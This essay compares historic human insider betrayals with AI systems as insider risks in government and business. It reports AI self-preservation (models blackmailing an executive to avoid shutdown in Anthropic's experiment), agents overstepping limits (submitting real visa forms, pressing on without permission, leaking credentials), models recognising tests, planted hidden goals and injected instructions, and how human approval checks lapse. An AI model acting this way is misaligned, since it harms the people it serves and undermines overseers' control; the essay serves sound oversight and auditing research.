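The CIA explained its lost Soviet sources in much the same way, one at a time. In early 1986 a senior official reviewed the cases for the director, William Casey, and concluded that each had failed because of its own problems. That might have explained any one loss, but it was a poor explanation for the cluster. If ten sources each had a one-in-five chance of being lost in a given year through unrelated mistakes, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. Those figures are only illustrative, and a broken code would explain the cluster as well as a mole would.

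Warning signs also reached different people, who seldom compared them. If 1 per cent of insiders are disloyal, and a sign is five times as common among them as among loyal insiders, seeing that sign in someone raises the chance that they are disloyal to about 5 per cent, which hardly justifies an investigation. Three independent signs of the same strength raise it to about 56 per cent, but if three managers each know of a different one, all three can reasonably do nothing. Spies are much rarer than this. If one insider in 10,000 is a spy, three such signs raise the chance to only about 1.2 per cent, enough to justify a discreet look at the records but not an accusation.

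Bunn and Sagan describe how this happened before the Fort Hood shooting. Two FBI-led task forces, in San Diego and Washington, each believed the other was monitoring Nidal Hasan's emails, but neither was. The Army kept detailed personal files only at local level and destroyed them when an officer moved. Officers also gave poor performers good reviews so that another command would take them, which they called "packaged for export". Ames's managers did much the same for him. One of Hanssen's supervisors thought him the strangest person he had ever worked with in the FBI, yet Hanssen's evaluations from that period were very favourable.

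Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97 per cent had caused concern to supervisors or colleagues beforehand. The figure covers only the guilty, which is also the weakness of ACFE's list of warning signs.

### Loyal organisations and compromised checks

Diamond mines and casinos assume that some of their staff will steal. Intelligence agencies and nuclear organisations are more likely to see their staff as a carefully screened elite, and their leaders praise staff loyalty because doing so is good for morale. Bunn and Sagan argue that such leaders can come to believe that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. These leaders may also benefit from suggesting that a rival's staff are less loyal, which may be one reason the FBI spent so long looking for Hanssen at the CIA.

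Telling people about this bias did little good. In 1986 a presidential advisory board reviewed the case of Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA trainee who sold secrets to the KGB. It criticised the agency's Soviet division for failing to "think the unthinkable", that one of its own officers might be a spy. That June Casey wrote to the head of the Directorate of Operations that he was appalled. Ames was still meeting his Soviet contact in Washington at the time, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. By contrast, SEC staff did suspect Madoff, but of the wrong offence.

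All five betrayers supplied evidence that other people used to judge them, such as Ames's reports on his own meetings and Crundwell's invoices. Insiders also learn how the checks work. According to Bunn and Sagan, Hanssen knew which moves within the FBI would have required a polygraph test, and avoided them. They also describe how a security company cheated in supposedly realistic exercises at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. Up to three weeks before a mock attack, managers told the guards how many attackers there would be and which buildings they would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the exercises helped earn $2.2 million in bonuses.

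### Angleton's search for moles

An institution that became too suspicious could also do great harm. The usual example is James Angleton, the CIA counterintelligence chief whose memory still influenced the search for Ames. Barry Royden told the story in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (2011), an article for the agency's own journal based mainly on classified internal studies.

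Angleton had reasons to fear betrayal. In wartime London he had learned how the British turned German agents and used them to deceive Berlin. Afterwards he became close to Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer. Philby visited the CIA 113 times between 1949 and 1951 and met Angleton on 22 of those visits. Philby was a Soviet spy, and in 1963 he fled to Moscow.

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, knew that a Soviet agent codenamed Sasha had worked for the CIA in Germany. He thought the man's name began with K and ended in "ski". He picked Klibanski from a list of CIA employees with Slavic names. It was the birth name of an officer called Peter Karlow. The FBI investigated Karlow thoroughly and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha. The CIA still pressed him to resign, reportedly at Angleton's urging.

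In 1964 further information from Golitsyn led investigators to the real Sasha, Igor Orlov, who had already stopped working for the CIA. Golitsyn had once ruled out a KGB agent at the level of a CIA country desk. Now he claimed there might be 30 moles in the agency. He had inside knowledge only of Orlov and was guessing at the rest from what he knew of KGB methods and from CIA files that Angleton had helped him obtain. The FBI joined the search in November 1964 and left it three months later. It accepted only Orlov among the suspects he named.

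The suspicion did lasting damage anyway. Richard Kovich, who worked on Soviet operations, had a career that stalled even though the FBI had found no basis for investigating him. David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, had supported Angleton's theory and still came under suspicion. Angleton's staff cleared Murphy in 1970, but Angleton continued to distrust him.

Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, suffered more than any of them. Golitsyn said the KGB had sent him to mislead the Americans, and the CIA kept Nosenko in isolation and interrogated him for more than three years. In 1968 its Office of Security concluded he was a genuine defector. He had provided information on about 2,000 KGB officers.

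Angleton's theory was almost impossible to disprove. He reasoned that the KGB had moles in the CIA, that the moles would tell it about any real source, and that every apparent source must therefore be under KGB control. He dismissed anyone from Soviet intelligence who vouched for Nosenko as another fake. He even rejected Dmitriy Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer and one of the most productive sources the CIA ever had. Veterans told Royden or the earlier investigators that this thinking had paralysed operations against the Soviet Union.

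Estimates of the number of victims vary. The journalist David Wise claimed that the search damaged or destroyed more than 120 careers and found no moles, according to Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*. Royden writes that "scores" of officers had their files reviewed, though the reviews would not necessarily have harmed them all. Congress passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family.

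Angleton's defenders insist that he protected far more than he harmed, according to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016). The operations he may have saved are hard to count. The internal studies may also have been hard on him, since senior CIA officers compiled them after his forced retirement. But the cases of Karlow and Kovich do not depend on those officers' opinions, because the FBI had found nothing against either man at the time.

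The search was also a poor way to find moles, because Angleton and Golitsyn had elaborate theories but hardly any independent records to test them against. The investigators who compared the dates of Ames's bank deposits with the dates of his lunches had such records, and that comparison would very probably not have harmed an innocent officer.

Too many false alarms can also make guards less careful. A new detection system at Y-12 produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards apparently grew tired of checking them. In 2012, as Bunn and Sagan recount, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences there. They hammered on the wall of a building full of weapons-grade uranium for some time before anyone responded.

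### Judging the signs in hindsight

The Senate committee that investigated the Ames case accused the CIA of "gross negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994). The committee already knew that Ames was guilty. An inquiry of this kind gathers every odd thing a known spy did, so its readers see 20 years of warning signs together. Ames's managers saw them a few at a time, alongside the odd behavior of many loyal colleagues.

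Karlow's case shows how convincing a false match can be. His original name fitted the clue, and he had served in Germany at about the right time. If he had been Sasha, investigators would surely have asked how anyone could have missed him. The CIA officer whom the FBI wrongly suspected of Hanssen's spying had also behaved suspiciously at times.

The murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is harder to judge. In June 1984 her government sent forces against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials then suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. In October two Sikh guards, one of them a long-serving favourite, shot her dead. Bunn and Sagan treat her refusal as a serious mistake, and it led to her death. But the proposal would have cast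 suspicion on every Sikh guard because of his religion, and nearly all of them were presumably loyal.

Some criticisms do not depend on hindsight, because the missing check would have made sense to someone who knew nothing about the betrayal. Dixon needed a second person to open its bank statements whoever its comptroller was. The SEC could reasonably have asked the share depository about any manager who claimed to hold billions of dollars in shares and had attracted repeated complaints. Neither check would have harmed an honest comptroller or money manager. Montes's politics, however, were not a good reason to suspect her of spying, because so many loyal Americans agreed with her.

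## Where the comparison with AI systems holds

There is fairly good evidence that government agencies now put AI systems in positions rather like those that Hanssen, Montes and Crundwell held, and that many users check these systems less as they get used to them. There is much less evidence that AI systems abuse their access, and much of it comes from laboratory tests.

### Access to government secrets

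In their June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that AI models were already running on the US Department of War's classified networks. The War Department's own *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports only that the department had signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their systems in two network environments called Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. The agreements show that the department intends to give AI systems access to classified networks, but not how much access they already had.

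The user figures for GenAI.mil are firmer. The department reported more than 1.3 million users in May, when the platform was five months old. About two months later, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, put the total at 1.7 million (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By September, the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The number of AI agents is less certain. The department reported hundreds of thousands in May, while Stanley later mentioned more than 100,000 custom agents, so the two figures may count different things.

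Stanley also said the department was looking at taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, which suggests that most of this use was still unclassified. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo gives it far less access than Hanssen had. Other plans would bring AI systems closer to sensitive work. The US Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a whole network defence team of AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

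The department also wants AI tools to help decide what counts as secret. In October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, ordered a pilot of such tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Hundreds of officials now make these decisions with outdated programs and make many errors. The pilot must begin within 180 days. If it meets its goals, the department will make the system its single authoritative reference for all original classification decisions.

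This plan would give the system a small task first, then a much larger one if the results are good. That is a sensible way to test competence, since officials can compare the system's decisions with those of experienced staff. But a pilot would probably not reveal that the system misclassified one important document in a million, whether by accident or by design. Similarly, Crundwell's employers had good evidence that she could do the accounts before they let her control all of them.

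### What "functionally indistinguishable" means

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the insider risks from AI models and from people are "functionally indistinguishable", because AI models now have authorised access to sensitive things and can take actions that could damage national security. The US government defines insider risk in terms of access and harm, so a model can meet the definition without having a motive.

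The claim is convincing about the kinds of harm. If a list of secret sources reaches a foreign government, the sources are in the same danger whether an employee or an AI agent sent it. The memorandum also points out that most of the US policies on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency could follow them fully and never examine its AI systems.

But the official definition also covers harm that an insider causes unwittingly, which makes the claim easier to support. An AI agent that mistakenly sends a file to the wrong address counts as an insider risk, as does a careless clerk. A badly configured mail server could do much the same, and few people would compare it to Hanssen. Comparing an AI system to a spy requires more, such as evidence that the system pursued a goal of its own or hid what it was doing.

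The memorandum contains even less about how likely the harm is. Two risks can involve the same damage but differ a thousandfold in probability. Nobody has a rate of betrayal for AI models to compare with the rate for cleared staff, which is also poorly known. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that the risk from AI may be higher than the risk from people, because agencies already have programmes to detect human insiders. If they are right, the two risks are distinguishable.

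### How users stop checking

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how people supervise an AI agent as they gain experience with it. The study analysed millions of interactions from two sources. One was Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, where the researchers could follow a whole session and count how often the user stepped in. The other was Anthropic's public API, through which other firms build products on its models. The API data covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could see only one action at a time.

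During the study, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

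Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervised the agent, but in a different way. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This conclusion is plausible, and if it is right, these users are more careful than the owner who stopped asking his bookkeeper for receipts. But most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with misconduct. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who watches for bad code may still miss an action that the agent had no permission to take.

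The rise in automatic approval may also exaggerate how much individuals changed. Some people probably switched off the approval prompts as soon as they found the setting, because they disliked interruptions. The users in this part of the study had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run without approval. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much they changed.

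The way Anthropic's staff used Claude Code is a closer parallel with trust based on good results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They had good reason to intervene less, since the agent needed less help, and Dixon's officials could have given the same reason for intervening less in Crundwell's work.

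Harder work also had less supervision. On the public API, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. However, only 0.8 per cent of all the actions appeared irreversible.

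Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment on how carefully people read what they approve. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

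| Measure | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Dangerous commands that paid testers caught | About 17% (early in a session) | About 5% (after 50 or more prompts) |

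The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check it had built, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The decline within a session could be due to boredom as much as trust, but either way the institution learns little about an action from the reviewer's approval.

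In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Together with the experiment, though, it suggests that a long list of approved actions is weak evidence that anyone examined them. In Dixon, a machine printed three signatures on each cheque, which gave a similarly false impression that people had checked it.

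These results come mostly from programming, where a user can run the software to see whether it works. Anthropic thought that trust might grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer takes more effort. But trust could also grow faster in those fields. Montes's readers could not easily test her judgements about Cuba, and they still came to rely on her.

### New models and old reputations

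A new AI model has no record of its own at release, but it can still gain access quickly if buyers trust the company that made it or liked the previous version. Similarly, the buyer of the small manufacturing firm let the bookkeeper keep all her access because the previous owner vouched for her.

Pentagon policy encourages such quick handovers. Under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, officials must make sure that vendors can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the instruction that this "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition." The rule favors companies that can replace their models quickly. It does not direct officials to skip testing, and the quoted wording does not mention reputation. But 30 days is little time to learn about a new model, so officials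 will probably rely on what they know of the vendor and its earlier models.

OpenAI's fame evidently did not exempt it from security checks. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI announced in mid-June 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil in July, but it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing.

Anthropic's autonomy study offers slight evidence that users carry their trust over from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during that time. If users had judged each model afresh, the length would probably have moved in jumps. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were building trust in the tool, but it also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements,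 either of which could have produced the same curve.

How much an earlier model's record should count depends on how similar the new model is. Suppose a company has released four models and all four proved safe. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely should put the chance that the fifth is unsafe at one in six. The four models are only four examples of the company's ability to make a safe model, even if each completed a hundred million tasks without harm. Confidence in the fifth should be higher if it differs only slightly from the fourth, and lower if it was trained with a new method.

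An AI company can also keep its access while out of favour. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarises a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, was nonetheless using Anthropic's Mythos model with help from half a dozen of the company's engineers. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this. The label came from a dispute over terms of use, so the agency was not ignoring evidence that the model had misbehaved. If the report is accurate, the model's usefulness seems to have mattered more to the agency than the company's official standing.

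### Philby's position

Most of the worry about AI insiders concerns theft and sabotage. Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, is more concerned about the judgements analysts reach with an AI system's help. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) compares such a system to Kim Philby.

Philby was a senior officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who spied for the Soviet Union for decades. He rose to run MI6's counterintelligence section against the Soviets. He later went to Washington as MI6's chief liaison with American intelligence, a job that often took him to the CIA. From these posts he could see whom the British and Americans suspected and which of their sources they valued, and he could influence how both countries understood the Soviet Union.

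Graves argues that an AI system could soon hold a similar position. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that within a couple of years the agency would build AI "co-workers" into its analysts' software to help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards. A system that summarises intelligence has to choose which reports to include. The analyst starts from that selection and may never learn what is missing. Graves argues that the system would have access, discretion and influence, while the agency could not easily see how it had made its choices. She does not claim that it would want to deceive anyone.

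Suppose 400 reports arrive overnight and an AI system picks 20 for the morning brief. Twelve of the 400 suggest that a neighbouring country is about to attack, but the system has learned to favour reports that agree with the prevailing view, and it leaves out all twelve. An editor who checks the brief against its 20 sources will find every sentence accurate. Somebody has to look at the rejected reports to discover the problem. A reviewer who reads 40 of the 380 at random has about a three-in-four chance of finding at least one of the warnings.

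Something similar has happened without AI. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli intelligence had reports of their preparations. But it assumed that Egypt would not fight until it had won air superiority, and that Syria would not fight alone, so it gave the reports too little weight. Graves uses the case to show how a trusted assumption can lead people to discount good evidence.

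The Israeli example supports her concern about selection, but it weakens the comparison with Philby, because no betrayal was needed for Israel's analysts to misread the evidence. A biased AI system might be closer to an honest analyst with a fixed idea than to a Soviet spy. The difference matters to an agency because an honest analyst, unlike a spy, will usually show his working when asked.

Graves also says more about what Philby could see than about any particular judgement he distorted. Similarly, the published review of Montes's case contains no finding that she slanted her analysis. Both cases show that a disloyal person can reach a position from which to mislead a government, but they are weaker evidence of how often such people do so.

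Her practical advice doesn't depend on the system having a motive. She recommends that agencies record which AI systems processed which data and which reports they were used to write. If an agency then discovers that a system has been distorting its analysis for six months, it will know which judgements to reopen. Repairing the model would not correct an intelligence estimate that a president has already read.

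### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence that AI models might misuse access is Anthropic's June 2025 experiment on what it calls "agentic misalignment". In the main scenario, as Graves describes it, researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned from the messages that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

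Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 leading models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, and some leaked confidential information in other versions of the test. The results therefore did not depend on one company's methods, although the developers may well have trained their models on much of the same text.

Graves is right that "The scenario was engineered. The response was not." But how often a model responds badly depends on the situations it is put in, and the researchers had put a secret, a threat and a deadline in the same inbox, which would seldom happen in a real office. The experiment showed that models could misuse legitimate access without anyone telling them to, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

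In May 2026 Anthropic reported much better results, with a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company thought that earlier models had picked up the behaviour from stories about machines that resist being switched off. It also found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour worked far better than only showing it examples.

A model that behaves well in such a test may have lost the tendency or may have recognised the test. Graves reports that when Anthropic tried to read the internal activity of two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the results suggested that the models suspected a test more often than their output showed. That makes a low score less reassuring, though it is not evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was pretending. The CIA had a similar difficulty with Ames's polygraph results, since he knew what the examiners were looking for.

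The experiment also provides little evidence about earned trust. The models had access to the email account from the start and misused it during a single task. None of them had spent months doing good work to get that access.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

In the first half of 2025, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer could cite very few real examples of AI insiders. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, mentioned a robot that had "kidnapped" twelve others. They were not surprised to find so few examples, because hardly anyone was thinking about the problem. By late 2026 there were more serious reports.

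On 29 October 2026, WIRED, relying on unnamed sources, reported that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon network that several intelligence agencies use. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the report, *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), the contractor wanted to automate some programming and gave the agent their own login, which had administrative access. The agent ran for about two months before anybody identified it. It appears to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of the network to an outside website with a known security weakness.

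The system held sensitive but unclassified information, and WIRED found no sign that hackers had reached a classified system. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) adds that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the website's weakness in this case. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, but it has not said who carried it out. The Pentagon declined to comment.

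The sources also told WIRED that Accenture did not initially report the breach to the government, although contractors must generally report such incidents within 72 hours. It is not publicly known whether that rule applied here. Matt Triner, who runs an IT consultancy in Washington, said that contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach. The same incentive leads many employers to keep quiet about fraud.

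If WIRED's account is right, the agent got its access because one person found it convenient, and no official had decided to trust it. The agent also worked under the contractor's name, so its actions would probably have appeared in a log of the system's users as the contractor's own. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate called this a common weakness and said that each agent should have its own identity. His company sells products that address the problem, but the advice is sound, because investigators need to know whether the agent or the person acted before they can hold either to account.

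Some officials agree. Rudolf Rojas, who leads a security team at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." He also doubted that, after cuts to its staff and contracts, his department could involve a person at every step. At the same event, reported in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), an official from Customs and Border Protection insisted on always involving a person. The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that this may achieve little if the person has to approve hundreds of prompts.

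A second incident involved the State Department. According to *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*, an Italian news report by TecnoAndroid, Anthropic was testing whether an AI agent could fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy did not work, so the agent went to the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The State Department said that it had processed none of them and that its systems were unharmed. Anthropic said that its agents may look for another route when they meet an obstacle, especially if their instructions are ambiguous.

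The applications continued for months, and the public learned of them only in the autumn. As with Hanssen's searches, the delay is a reason to doubt that anyone would quickly notice a more harmful act. But neither incident looks much like espionage. The agent that filled in visa forms was trying to complete its assigned task in a way nobody had authorised. The agent on the Pentagon network may also have been doing what it took to be its job. A human employee who behaved like this would seem careless or overzealous, and the usual remedy would be clearer instructions and narrower access.

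### The case that is missing

Neither incident, and none of the experiments, involved an AI system that behaved well for a long time to gain access and then exploited it. This possibility is the strongest reason to distrust a good record, but so far it rests on theory, such as Sobel's model of an enemy who tells the truth until the stakes are high enough.

There has been little time for a case of betrayal by an AI system to appear. GenAI.mil was only five months old in May 2026, whereas Ames had worked for the CIA for 23 years before he first sold a secret. A system that was still waiting for better access would also be as hard to spot as a patient human betrayer. But we would also expect to see no cases if no such system existed, so their absence is not evidence that one does.

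Even a suspicious case might be hard to interpret. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its invoices for a year without trouble, then lets it make payments, and in the first week it sends £50,000 to the wrong account. The agent may have been waiting for the chance, or it may equally have been prone to that mistake all along and had no opportunity to make it while it could only read. The year of good behaviour fits both explanations. To tell them apart, investigators would need evidence that the agent had held back during that year because its access was too limited.

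## Where the comparison with AI systems fails

Investigators who wondered whether the invoice agent had waited a year for its chance could run an experiment that would be impossible with a bookkeeper. They could have a thousand copies of the agent make payments, telling half that a clerk will check every payment and the other half that nobody will. An ordinary mistake should appear about equally often in both halves. If money was misdirected only by copies told that nobody would check, the investigators would have good reason to suspect that the agent had acted deliberately.

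AI systems differ from people in several other ways that affect how far an institution can trust them. Some differences make AI systems easier to trust than people and others make them harder to trust, but most are smaller than they first appear.

### Training instead of hiring

Employers hire people whose characters are already formed. The CIA's psychological assessment described Ames as a loner, poorly suited to winning over strangers, and the agency could only reject him or put up with him. A developer that finds an unwelcome trait in a model can change the training and produce another version, which in principle makes AI easier to trust.

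In practice, developers cannot change one trait of an AI system without affecting others. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026, the company had reduced "model laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. But in tests the model sometimes pressed on without asking permission, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against that risk. A clerk whose manager tells her to stop giving up so easily seldom starts opening other departments' files without permission.

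Developers may also not know which trait they have produced. Training rewards outputs, and a model could give the right outputs for more than one reason, just as Montes could write good reports to benefit two employers. Control over a model's traits is therefore much more useful if somebody can check the result.

### No salary, grudge or fear of prison

Ames wanted money, and Montes wanted to help Cuba. Graves points out that AI models do not betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. A model has no debts and no missed promotion to resent. It therefore lacks many of the usual reasons for spying, but it also leaves no financial evidence like the bank deposits that exposed Ames.

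Foreign recruitment takes a different form with AI systems. The Cubans reached Montes through a fellow student and a dinner in New York. Martin and Mercer describe quicker routes into an AI system. A hostile state could arrange for an organisation to buy a system that already has a hidden fault. Or someone could hide instructions in text the system reads, such as an order to forget its earlier instructions and list the senior managers' salaries. A loyal clerk who found such an order in a supplier's invoice would probably report it, but a model might follow it.

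Someone who controlled the training could go further. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. One of their methods needed only 6,000 example conversations, half of them ordinary. To do this to a commercial model, a foreign intelligence service would first have to get into the developer's training process, which should be much harder.

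Fear of prison can't deter an AI system. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might tamper with a model instead. Threatening the model itself could backfire, since a planned shutdown prompted the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment. Martin and Mercer also say it is unclear whether an AI system could be meaningfully accountable, and that nobody has agreed who should be accountable in its place.

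The threat of prison did not stop any of the five betrayers, though it seems to make people easier to trust than AI systems, which cannot be jailed. A victim can also sue the companies behind a model. Dixon's auditors and bank agreed to pay the city $40 million, although neither had stolen anything.

Ordinary vetting carries over only loosely. Martin and Mercer suggest some rough equivalents, each of which has an obvious weakness:

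| Check on a person | Nearest equivalent for a model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CV | Model card, a document describing a model's purpose and test results | The developer usually writes it |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute might keep | It was only a suggestion in 2025 |
| Nationality | Where the developer designed and trained the model | It says little about any particular model |
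| Debts and associates | The data used in training | Buyers may be unable to inspect it |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of a model's "personality" | Results are patchy and depend on the instructions given |

Martin and Mercer add that more than a century of research on human behaviour has no counterpart for AI systems. This is a real disadvantage, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. They acknowledge that security staff still struggle to find valid and reliable signs that a person is about to betray their institution. Researchers can also repeat experiments on a model as often as they need to.

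### Testing on a scale no employer could match

The CIA gave Ames two polygraph tests while he was spying. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming agent.

Suppose a model passed 54,000 such tests without a failure. Its developer could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar tasks was below about one in 18,000, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time. The developer would have far better evidence than any employer has about a new clerk. But a system that handled a million tasks a day could still fail about 55 times a day, and the developer would learn little from the tests about tasks unlike those in the simulation.

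Tests of ordinary work may also miss a hidden purpose, so some researchers plant one in a model and see whether an auditor can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into 56 versions of Llama. Besides the loyalty to Russia, they included opposition to AI regulation and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. Each behaviour was trained into four versions, which combined two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An intelligence agency could hardly test its investigators this way, because it would have to recruit real moles.

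The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target with each set of tools.

| Audits | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only, all targets | 35.5% |
| With the best tool, which gives the target many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |
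| Easiest group of targets, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of targets, average across tools | 22.2% |

The hardest group had learned their behaviour from example conversations, with no description of it, and had been trained more strongly not to confess. No tool worked much better on them than plain conversation.

These averages conceal large differences. Using conversation alone, the auditor found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. At that rate, 36 audits would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Nobody could interrogate an employee from scratch 36 times, but auditing a model that many times would be fairly cheap. However, the audits would produce 360 guesses, and somebody would have to recognise the right one, much as Angleton had to sort through many suspects.

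The auditor also knew there was something to find, so these results do not show how often it would accuse a harmless model. One tool, intended to make a target more honest, often made it confess to faults it did not have, and the success rate with this tool fell to 22.3 per cent.

Real audits could do better or worse than these figures. A stronger auditor with more time might find more, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted by such narrow training may be easier to find than a fault that developed during ordinary training.

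### Turning internal activity into text

A polygraph examiner has to infer what a person is thinking from sweat and pulse. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a model, but the record is long lists of numbers, called activations, that people cannot read. In May 2026 Anthropic published a way of translating them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes it.

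The method uses two extra copies of the model. The first receives an activation and describes it in a few paragraphs. The second sees only this description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers score as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean).

The reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. If the second copy can rebuild most of the numbers from the text, the text must contain much of the information in them, but some of its sentences could still be false.

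To check that the descriptions had some connection to the model's behavior, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The model rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the change back into numbers and added those numbers to the model's activity. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts, usually to "mouse" or "house".

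They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of an automated grader, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to identify this goal as the common cause of dozens of odd behaviours. According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the translations but no training data. Without the translations, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internal activity.

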